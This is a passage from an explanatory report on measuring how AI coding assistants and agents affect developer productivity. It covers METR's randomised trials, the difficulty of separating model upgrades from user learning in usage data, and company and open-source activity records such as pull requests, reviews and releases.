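Another objection is that many of the developers were using an unfamiliar editor. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and some used their usual editor for the tasks where AI was not allowed. But among those who used similar editors for both kinds of task, the slowdown was 24%, and previous Cursor users did no better than the rest. METR's breakdown by hours of Cursor use includes too few experienced users to show whether much longer practice would help.

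Having developers time themselves doesn't seem to have distorted the result much. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' own reports. Another possible source of distortion is that METR paid developers $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. This was true with and without AI, but waiting for AI gave them more opportunities to get distracted, and one developer spent that time on Twitter.

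The choice of projects limits how widely the result applies more than any of these problems does. Most programmers don't work on a mature codebase they have known for five years, with reviewers who are strict about style, tests and documentation. In early tests on some of the same projects, Becker and colleagues found that an agent working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests, which might be good enough for a prototype. The researchers say their findings are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they do not claim that AI slows down most developers.

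### The second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were becoming common. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the others came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as an unreliable signal.

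| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The +19% in the table covers all 16 original developers and the −18% only the ten who came back, so the table does not show the same people going from 19% slower to 18% faster. If AI helps least on large, mature projects, as the first trial would suggest, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated gain was smaller. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that this difference may well be due to chance. Both intervals also include zero, so neither result would be convincing evidence of a time saving even if the trial had run perfectly.

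METR's trial had problems, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without it. According to METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive. METR thinks the reluctance came mainly from higher expectations of AI, but that the lower pay probably contributed.

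A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would help with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts the time to 95 minutes for eight of them and to 40 minutes for the other two, so the average falls to 84 minutes, a saving of 16%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show a saving of only 5%, which is correct for the other eight but too low for the developer's work as a whole. Randomisation can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

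The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks are missing. The same bias arises when people who get the most from AI refuse to take part, so the trial may also have missed the most enthusiastic users of AI, whose results would be especially interesting.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the times for the rest would understate how long work takes without AI, which would again make AI look less helpful.

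Agents caused a different problem, because people can do something else while an agent works. A developer might spend five minutes giving an agent instructions, work on another task for 40 minutes, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The agent's task would take 15 minutes of the developer's attention but 55 minutes from start to finish. METR wanted developers to report the time they actively spent, but some who ran several agents found this hard. The resulting errors could make the estimate too high or too low, and they will matter more as people run more agents at once.

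METR concludes that the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates. This seems likely, though it assumes that developers withheld the tasks AI would have helped with most. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about AI's overall effect, but the assumption depends on their ability to tell which tasks AI will help with more than others, and the first trial suggested that they can.

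A reanalysis of the second trial, TFD's (2026) blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, points to the same conclusion. It estimates that AI reduced time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying alternatives and gives no uncertainty intervals, so the difference could be partly chance. Only tasks that would take more than an hour without AI can be in the 12% group, so the difference may also reflect task length rather than developers' ability to predict where AI helps.

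TFD then roughly adjusts for selection and gets a saving of 20%. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those that benefited most in the data, including one developer with an estimated saving of 25%. These assumptions deliberately favour AI, and TFD does not present the 20% as a best guess. Since METR thinks fewer tasks were missing, a smaller correction seems more reasonable. But the data can't show how much AI would have helped on tasks that developers never submitted, such as the one that would have taken 20 hours without it.

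### From AI against no AI to model against model

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, states that its new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models, but also describes this kind of trial as "now unreliable". The claim of acceleration is rather strong, given that the intervals for both estimates include zero. METR's fuller account of the trial is more cautious and calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement since early 2025. METR believed that AI was helping more by early 2026 largely because of conversations with the developers.

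METR considered paying people more to take part in short, intensive trials, which might reduce how many tasks they withhold. It also considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so each person would work either entirely with AI or entirely without. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be noisier. METR has since tried other sources of evidence, including a survey and transcripts of sessions with coding agents.

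Another option was to go back to giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published at the end of November 2026, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

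Participants in the pilot couldn't withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot therefore measures the advantage of one model over another, not the advantage of having AI, so its 1.8 can't be compared with the 19% slowdown to measure progress. A single task like the pilot's also has a clear target, the script's running time, while a maintainer fixing a bug has to satisfy a reviewer.

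Models have improved greatly since both trials. By early 2026, even METR's expanded set of test tasks was nearly too easy to measure their abilities, and in April METR published early evidence that agents could complete some coding tasks that take weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly in November and becoming harder to measure. Tests of models working alone don't directly measure how much time they save developers on a mature project. But a developer who repeated the first trial today could hand over whole tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have left half finished.

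## Separating better models from more skilled users

The ten developers who returned for METR's second trial had better models than before and several more months of practice with AI. Even a precise measurement of how much faster they had become would not have shown whether the models or the practice was responsible. Usage telemetry has the same problem on a larger scale. Dohmke and colleagues attributed rising acceptance rates to learning, although GitHub was upgrading Copilot in the same months.

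If the productivity gains come from practice, it makes sense for a company to train people and to be wary of switching tools. If they come from better models, a newcomer next year will do about as well as a veteran, and training matters much less.

### A month of practice is also a month of upgrades

A person's tenure with an assistant is today's date minus the date they started, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose a group of programmers starts in January and accepts 28% of suggestions, and by July accepts 31%. Learning might be adding half a point a month while the model stays the same, or model upgrades might be adding it while the programmers learn nothing. Both explanations predict 28.5% in February, 29% in March and so on, so no amount of data on this group can show which is correct.

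Adding a second group of users who start in July may not settle whether learning or the model upgrade explains the rise. These users have had no time to learn, so they should accept 28% of suggestions if the cause is learning and 31% if it is the upgrade. But a rate of 28% would not rule out the upgrade, because July's newcomers may be less suited to the tool than January's were. The keenest programmers tend to sign up first, so later ones might start three percentage points lower, and the better model would then offset that difference.

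Let L be the monthly gain from learning, U the monthly gain from upgrades, and N the amount by which each month's newcomers are better suited to the tool than the previous month's. N is negative if the keenest people start using it first.

| Comparison | Held constant | Monthly difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each user with their own past | The person | L + U |
| Longer-standing and newer users in the same week | The date | L − N |
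| This month's newcomers with last month's | Tenure | U + N |

In the learning story, L is 0.5 and the others are zero. In the upgrade story, U is 0.5, N is −0.5 and L is zero. Both stories give 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the last column. Making all three comparisons doesn't distinguish the two stories because one comparison is the sum of the other two, (L − N) + (U + N) = L + U, which leaves only two independent equations for three unknowns.

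Dohmke and colleagues compared each user with their own past in an "individual fixed effects" analysis. This method can't separate learning from upgrades, because a user's tenure and the calendar advance together. Adjusting for the calendar month as well doesn't solve this, because an analysis that accounts for both the person and the month can't estimate a steady effect of tenure.

The effects of better models and more skilled users are easier to tell apart when they are not steady. If everyone's acceptance rate jumps by two percentage points on the day of a release, whether they started last week or last year, the release is the obvious explanation. If every group improves quickly in its first month and then levels off, regardless of when it started, that suggests learning. But an upgrade that people take weeks to exploit would look like a small jump followed by slow learning, and a vendor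 that ships small changes every week may never produce a visible jump.

### Old and new users in the same week

Comparing users of different tenure in the same week largely removes the effect of model upgrades. Anthropic (2026) did this in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. In conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. Comparing users only within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, reduced the gap to about 3 points. Adding controls for the model, the country and the type of use raised it to about 4 points.

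People used different models even within one week, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 at about that time and paying users could choose between several models. Controlling for the model deals with this, although choosing the right model for a job is arguably part of the skill being measured. Controlling for the task has the same problem, since an experienced user may have learned which tasks Claude handles well.

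*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) relies on Claude's own ratings of whether each conversation succeeded. Anthropic checked such ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, and a simple question about success agreed with the human better than an elaborate one. Appel and colleagues are confident that their measures point in the right direction but warn against treating them as exact. In their November 2025 sample, Claude rated 67% of all conversations successful, and 61% of those about software development.

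A transcript doesn't show whether the code worked after the user copied it, so ratings of success based on transcripts can be wrong. These errors may also vary with how long someone has used the assistant. Success is easier to recognize when the user said exactly what they wanted, and a failed session may look fine if the user gave up without complaint.

The sample also includes much more than coding. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on the Claude.ai website, and 42% of conversations were personal. Programmers had been moving their work from the website to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the programmers who relied most on AI may have been dropping out of the website data.

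Anthropic suggests that people may learn by using Claude, but it also gives two rival explanations. One is that early adopters may have been more technical from the start. Its data make this plausible, because more casual users were signing up around February, and people who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Controlling for the task doesn't remove this difference between users, since two people may both ask for help with a spreadsheet formula when only one of them understands spreadsheets.

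Survivorship could also produce the gap, since the data exclude people who signed up a year earlier and quit. If half of newcomers succeeded in 55% of their conversations and the other half in 77%, and just over half of the less successful group then quit, the average would rise from 66% to 70%, which is the whole 4-point gap.

Both problems make learning look larger than it is, so six months of practice probably adds less than the estimated 3 to 4 points. It could still add more if long-standing users bring harder versions of the same task. Anthropic expects to separate these explanations better as it collects more data. Following the same people would show how much survivorship matters, but they would also be using newer models in their later conversations.

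Comparing newcomers' first weeks across years avoids most of the survivorship problem, because few people have had time to stop using the tool. If programmers who started in 2026 did much better in their first week than those who started in 2023, practice with that tool could not be the reason. But someone new to Copilot in 2026 may have been using ChatGPT for three years, and late adopters differ from early ones in other ways too, so the users would have changed as well as the model.

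### Running old prompts on a new model

Assigning models at random lets a vendor compare them over the same period, among users with similar tenure and habits. The vendor can do this by giving half of its users the new model, as GitHub does before a release. In the first week, however, people using the new model still have habits they formed with the old one. After several months, the difference between the groups will also include whatever people have learned to do with the better model.

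Replaying prompts can separate these two parts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method with image generators rather than coding tools in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they asked people to reproduce a target picture by writing at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. They randomly assigned each person either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which. Their analysis covers 1,893 participants, including a third group whose prompts another AI model rewrote.

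Software scored how closely each image matched the target, with 1 as a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those using DALL-E 2, a fairly small difference compared with the variation between images. Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. The new images scored 0.0084 higher than the originals, so the better model accounted for 51% of the gain. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored higher still, and the researchers attribute the remaining 49% to prompting.

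The even split is imprecise. The prompting effect is estimated at 0.0079 with a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting could account for a small part of the gain or nearly all of it. Also, nobody in the experiment went through an upgrade. The estimate comes from comparing people who saw only DALL-E 2's pictures with people who saw only DALL-E 3's, and both groups had less than half an hour to adapt.

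People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of people using DALL-E 2, with about the same proportion of descriptive words. They seem to have noticed that the model could make use of more detail. When the researchers ran these longer prompts on DALL-E 2, the prompts did not do detectably better than the ones people had written for it. The difference was 0.0020, which could easily be due to chance.

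In the third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%, often by adding details that users hadn't asked for. An upgrade to a coding product may likewise change both the model and how the tool builds its prompts.

Replaying inline completions would be fairly easy because each request is a snapshot of the code around the cursor. Conversations with an agent are harder to replay. A programmer's second message, such as "no, keep the old function name", makes sense only if the model changed the name. A researcher could replay only the opening request, but that would not measure the programmer's skill in correcting the agent later.

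### When a skill is worth more on a better model

Suppose researchers test old and new prompts with both an old and a new model, and score programmers' results out of 100 for each of the four combinations.

| | Old prompts | New prompts | Gain from new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 51 | 1 |
| New model | 56 | 62 | 6 |
| Gain from new model | 6 | 11 | |

Changing both the model and the prompts raises the score by 12 points. If the company changes the model first, the model adds 6 points and the prompts then add 6. If it changes the prompts first, they add 1 point and the model then adds 11. Both accounts are correct, because 5 of the 12 points appear only when the company uses the new model and the new prompts together.

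The value of the prompting skill therefore depends on the model. A company that taught the new style of prompting while still using the old model would see a gain of 1 point and might well cancel the course. After the upgrade, the same course would produce a gain of 6 points. A dashboard would show a rise of 6 points in the week of the upgrade and another 6 as people changed how they wrote prompts. A manager would probably credit the later rise entirely to learning, even though it also depended on the new model.

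The split that Jahani and colleagues report between the model and the prompts also depends on their choice to count the model first. Counting the prompts first would attribute 0.0020 of the 0.0164 total, or about 12%, to prompting and 88% to the model.

Better models can also make skill less valuable. Jahani and colleagues model the quality of a result as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort they put in. A user who chooses x to maximize quality minus kx, where k is the burden of each unit of effort, reaches a quality of 1 − k/(θs). If k is 0.1 and the model's capacity is 0.5, doubling a user's skill from 0.5 to 1 raises quality from 0.6 to 0.8. If the capacity is 1, the same doubling raises quality only from 0.8 to 0.9. The experiment gave some support to this, since people with weaker results gained slightly more from DALL-E 3.

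The formula treats skill as one general ability, but the new prompts in the table suit a particular model. Programmers probably need both general and model-specific skills. A better agent might be able to work from a vague bug report, making careful wording less important, but it also makes learning to hand over a whole feature worthwhile.

Randomised training would measure the value of a prompting skill more directly. A company could send half of its programmers, chosen at random, on a course and leave the rest to work as usual with the same model. Differences in tenure, early adoption and upgrades would then balance out between the groups. The result would still combine the effect of the techniques with that of any extra enthusiasm from the course, and it would be too low if people passed on what they learned to colleagues in the other group. It would also be little guide to the effects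 of months of unguided practice, or to how much the course would help with next year's model.

### Experience with AI and experience with the work

Studies of programmers mostly lack this kind of control. Some measure practice in hours instead of days since sign-up. This measure is less closely tied to the date, because two people who start on the same day may practise for very different numbers of hours. In METR's first trial, where AI slowed developers down on average, Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

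Only one developer in the trial had used Cursor for more than 50 hours. *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that this developer worked 38% faster with AI. It also quotes the software engineer Simon Willison, whose intuition was that the trial mainly showed something about the learning curve of AI-assisted development.

This could be right, but one developer is weak support for it. Developers averaged only about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without, and the study didn't randomly assign this developer to 50 hours of practice. A developer who found Cursor useful from the first day would have had more reason to keep using it.

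Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago examined work experience in a 2025 study of Cursor's agent. The study covered tens of thousands of developers in 1,000 organisations, according to the trade publication LeadDev. The acceptance rate for agent-written code was 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience, according to a summary on the website Plushcap. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average developer and one more experienced than five sixths of the others. At Microsoft, by contrast, less productive developers had accepted slightly more of Copilot's completions.

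RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article about the same study, suggests that people who can specify a task clearly get more from agents. Experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work. But the difference in planning was only 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of experience. Even if planning raised a person's acceptance rate by 20 points, that would explain a gap of 0.3 points (0.016 × 20). If the average acceptance rate were 50%, a 6% difference would be 3 points, so nearly all of it would need another cause. Experienced developers may give agents more suitable tasks, or may judge code faster and ask for fewer changes.

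Sarkar also measures experience in years of work, not time spent using Cursor. The finding shows that people who know more about programming use an agent differently, but not whether anyone improves with practice.

Users' knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. Sessions with novices ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

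The researchers compared sessions from the same month, with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, which removes most of the effect of model upgrades. However, they judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly for reasons outside the user's control could make that user look like a novice, which would exaggerate the gap between novices and experts.

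*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* comes closer to observing practice with an agent. Four engineers at a German robotics firm worked on six kinds of task on one day, and three returned eight weeks later. Because of the firm's confidentiality rules, the researchers ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on a local server. Vendor upgrades, a problem in most usage data, therefore couldn't explain any change between the two days.

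But the researchers changed the setup between the two days. On the first day they gave the agent three prepared "skills", or sets of instructions, which the engineers almost never used. For the second day they gave it a programming manual and project rules that it consulted automatically. An automatic checker found 25 breaches of the firm's coding standards in the agent-assisted work on the first day and 16 on the second, when there was less work to check. The researchers think the manual caused the drop.

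The engineers' own progress is even harder to see. They finished 3 of 12 tasks with the agent on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second. Each engineer also switched tasks between the days, so nobody did the same kind of task with the agent twice. The study therefore offers little support for the "strong learning curve" it describes.

They also conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished 2 of 6 tasks with the agent. Another engineer, who had ten years' experience with the robot software but rarely or never used AI, finished none. But a colleague who used AI only a few times a month finished 1 of 3, the same proportion as the daily user.

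### Skill saved in a file

Programmers can also write down what they have learned about working with an agent in a file such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules. The file might tell the agent to run certain checks before finishing, or to follow the team's naming rules. Once it is in the project, newcomers benefit from it on their first day, so the skill it stores no longer depends on the user's tenure. The project's history also records when the file changed.

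*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied configuration files in open-source projects that had adopted coding agents. It used difference-in-differences with similar projects as controls, and focused on projects where an agent was the first AI tool. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without the files and 27% in projects with them. The number of commits rose by 38% without the files and 28% with them.

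The files may have helped the agents write simpler code, but the researchers also suggest that careful teams may be more likely to write such files and may have used better models. The projects with files were more popular and more active to begin with. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked for the files in November 2025, so some teams may have added them after adopting agents.

The gap could also be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the two increases are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. Their difference is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.14 if the estimates are independent, so it is not statistically significant. This calculation is only approximate because the two estimates share a pool of control projects.

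In a separate sample of company projects, teams had never changed 74% of their configuration files after adding them. Newer models were presumably still receiving old instructions, like the old prompts in the replay experiment. A two-by-two test would therefore be practical. Researchers could run the same coding tasks on an older and a newer model, with and without a project's file, and see whether the file helps the newer model more or less.

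### Varying the model and nothing else

*Vibe Coding*, the 2026 review, found no study among its sources that varied the model generation while holding developers' experience and task complexity constant. The reviewers aimed to cover all the controlled trials but did not search systematically, and they finished before METR published its pilot in November. The pilot comes close to such a study, since everyone did the same task and METR randomly assigned the two Claude models. Its 1.8-fold difference in speed includes both what the newer model did by itself and any changes in how people worked over the eight hours.

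Larger studies compare kinds of tool rather than versions of a model. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous ones. Autonomous agents arrived last, when the models were better and many of the agents' users had already spent years working with AI.

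A trial to separate the two causes would randomly assign programmers both a model and a level of training, giving the four combinations in the two-by-two table. It would have to be large. Lijo estimated that METR's design would need about 1,350 tasks to detect a 10% effect. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the effect of training between two models would take about four times as many, or some 5,400, because the trial would have to compare two effects, each estimated from half of the data.

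## Activity records from companies and open-source projects

Software companies keep records of millions of tasks, whereas nobody has run a trial with 5,400. Every commit, pull request and review creates a dated entry with somebody's name on it, whether or not the company meant to study AI. These records have become the main evidence on coding agents, partly because there are few randomised trials and partly because agents produce no accepted suggestions to count.

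| Record | What a rise can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | People or agents are saving more changes | Whether the changes are bigger, better or wanted |
| Merged pull requests | More changes are passing the project's review | How strict the review is and how much each change does |
| Review time | Reviewers have a backlog, or the code is harder to check | Which of these it is, and how closely anyone read the code |
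| Releases | More versions are reaching users | How much is new in each version and whether anyone uses it |

Releases are the closest of the four to something a customer would notice, but they are the rarest. A developer might make 20 commits a week and publish one release a month, so a study needs far more developers to detect a change in releases than in commits.

### Counting keystrokes

Some records are much less informative than these. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, used logs from JetBrains's code editors to compare 400 users of the company's AI assistant with 400 non-users. They measured productivity by the number of characters people typed in the editor. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the monthly total rose by an average of 587 characters a month for AI users and 75 for non-users. By the end of the 24 months, users were typing about 14,000 more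 characters a month than at the start, and non-users about 1,800 more.

Typing is an odd measure of productivity here, because an assistant is supposed to reduce it. A programmer who pastes in a 600-character function has typed almost nothing, while one who writes it by hand, deletes it and writes it again has typed 1,200 characters. AI users' deletions also grew faster, by 102 a month compared with 7.6 for non-users, so some of the extra typing may have been rework.

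How the researchers chose the two groups could also explain part of the gap. Users had to use the assistant every month from April to October 2024, so all of them were active in their editors throughout that period. Non-users needed only some activity in October 2022 and October 2024, so they could include people who took the summer of 2024 off, and any idle month counted as zero. Non-users may also have had Copilot or ChatGPT. Sergeyuk and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused the extra typing, and their data give little reason to think it did.

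### Adoption at different times

Companies rarely give everyone a tool on the same day, so researchers can use difference-in-differences even when nearly everyone ends up with it. Suppose Ana starts using an agent in March and Ben starts in June. From March to May, researchers can compare Ana with Ben, who hasn't started yet. In this approach, called a staggered design, they line people up by the month they started and average many such comparisons.

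The method usually assumes that both people's output would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers can partly check this assumption by looking at earlier months. If Ana's output was already rising faster than Ben's in January and February, the assumption looks doubtful. But the check can't detect anything else that changed in March, such as the start of a busy project.

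The simplest version of the method also gives the wrong estimate when the effect grows over time. Suppose the agent adds one pull request to Ana's monthly total in March, two in April, three in May and four in June. Ben starts using it in June, and it raises his total by one. Ana's total also rises by one from May to June, so comparing Ben with Ana gives an effect of zero. Newer versions of the method avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted. As a tool spreads, fewer of those people remain, and they become less typical.

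### Microsoft's terminal agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as the company introduced two terminal-based coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years, so the study estimates only what the terminal agents added to the older tools.

Engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI when their colleagues used it. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks than if none had. An increase of that size in the odds would raise a 10% chance of trying it in a given week to 26%. Engineers who already merged a lot of code were more likely both to try the tool and to keep using it. Those who had used Copilot in their editors were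 more likely to try it but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to. Career stage and years at Microsoft mattered much less. People may copy their colleagues, but similar people also tend to work together, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

To estimate the effect on output, the researchers selected engineers who used either agent in the first week of the rollout and had merged at least two pull requests in a recent four-week period. They randomly divided a sample of non-users into ten groups and fitted a statistical model relating the adopters' daily pull requests to those of the ten groups over the previous 461 days. They then used the model and the groups' later figures to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from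 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

This method accounts for anything that affected both adopters and non-adopters, but not for anything that affected only one group. The researchers tested for that by pretending the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. This is reassuring about the months before the rollout, but less so about the months after it, because the comparison group contains only people who never tried an agent during the whole period. An engineer who went on parental leave in January, for example, would have had no occasion to try one and would have merged nothing. If the group contained many such people, the prediction would be too low and the 24% too high.

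Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter use, with a regression of this form:

log(expected pull requests) = engineer's usual level + company-wide level that week + effect of days of use

Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This comparison doesn't depend on non-adopters, but a week full of job interviews leaves less time both to use an agent and to merge pull requests. The researchers call the result an association. The 24% figure, despite its problems, seems a better guide to the agents' effect.

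The same method gives a gain of 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. Different engineers used each tool and may have used them for different work, so the gap isn't good evidence that Copilot CLI is better. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

### More code at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied whole companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. These events include code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task-tracking system.

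Chen and Stratton use a staggered design with the firm as the unit. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, they dated a firm's adoption from the start of its first business licence for Copilot or Cursor. The design assumes that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as firms that adopted later or never. They defend this assumption by arguing that legal and security approval takes much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible for firms that adopted a few months apart, but less so for firms that adopted years apart.

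| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

"Assistants" here means tools for suggestions and chat, not agents. Completed tasks are Jira issues, which count as resolved once the code is in use, and completed projects are larger groups of issues. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in final output. Chen and Stratton contrast this with the 30% rise in lines of code, but the 23% rise in pull requests is probably a fairer comparison, since AI tends to write longer code. Even so, a firm with 23% more pull requests and at most 12% more finished tasks would have at least 10% more pull requests per task (1.23 / 1.12 = 1.10).

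If tasks became bigger, counting them would understate output. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task and found no change in the average. Firms may also have produced the same amount with fewer people. They found no significant change in the number of engineers, but that estimate is rough and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%. Some of the missing output may be late, because projects take months to finish and many firms had only recently adopted agents.

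### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton's explanation is that agents create more work for reviewers. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Assistants added few pull requests, so they would have created much less work for reviewers.

Suppose a team opens 50 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 55. Agents raise the number opened by 23%, to about 62. The team can merge only 55, 10% more than before, and the queue grows by seven a week. After ten weeks, 70 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than a week for review. If each one also needs more comments and another round of changes, the reviewers' capacity falls below 55 and most of the gain disappears.

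In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang quantify this idea using public projects, where researchers can follow code as far as a published release. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because people who leave no public trace of using AI may still use it privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

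| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, are the sums in the last column. The 30% adds 10% from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 to 20% from people who adopted agents in 2025, so it doesn't come from a single group of developers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary for managers, nevertheless describes it as a comparison with developers who didn't use AI.

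The people also differ from row to row. Because the researchers measure each person's change against their own earlier average, they had to leave out anyone with no releases before adoption, which removed nearly nine tenths of the agent users. Those who remained were probably more active than average, and active developers gain less. Interactive agents raised commits by 62% in the most active quarter, compared with 109% overall. Some of the drop from 109% to 20% may therefore reflect the change in sample, although the researchers report that the effects shrink from stage to stage at every level of activity.

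To describe the shrinkage, they fit a formula in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work that AI has not changed. If output at one stage grows by a factor of A, output at the next grows by:

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting this into the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for the number of files changed (the measured factor was 1.51). Repeating the step gives 1.30 for commits (measured 1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The fit is good, though the researchers chose two parameters to match the five measured numbers. With unlimited code, A^−3 becomes zero and the number of files changed still grows by only 59%, because somebody has to turn the code into something usable.

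Interactive agents exceeded that limit, raising the number of files by 187%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help with later stages as well as with writing code. If they are right, the limit can move as agents take on more of the work. The result could also mean that the formula is wrong. The formula does not show that review causes the shrinkage, and a developer who writes twice as much code may not have twice as many things worth releasing.

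An increase in software releases doesn't necessarily mean that people use more software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. But new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to try them.

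### An order to double output

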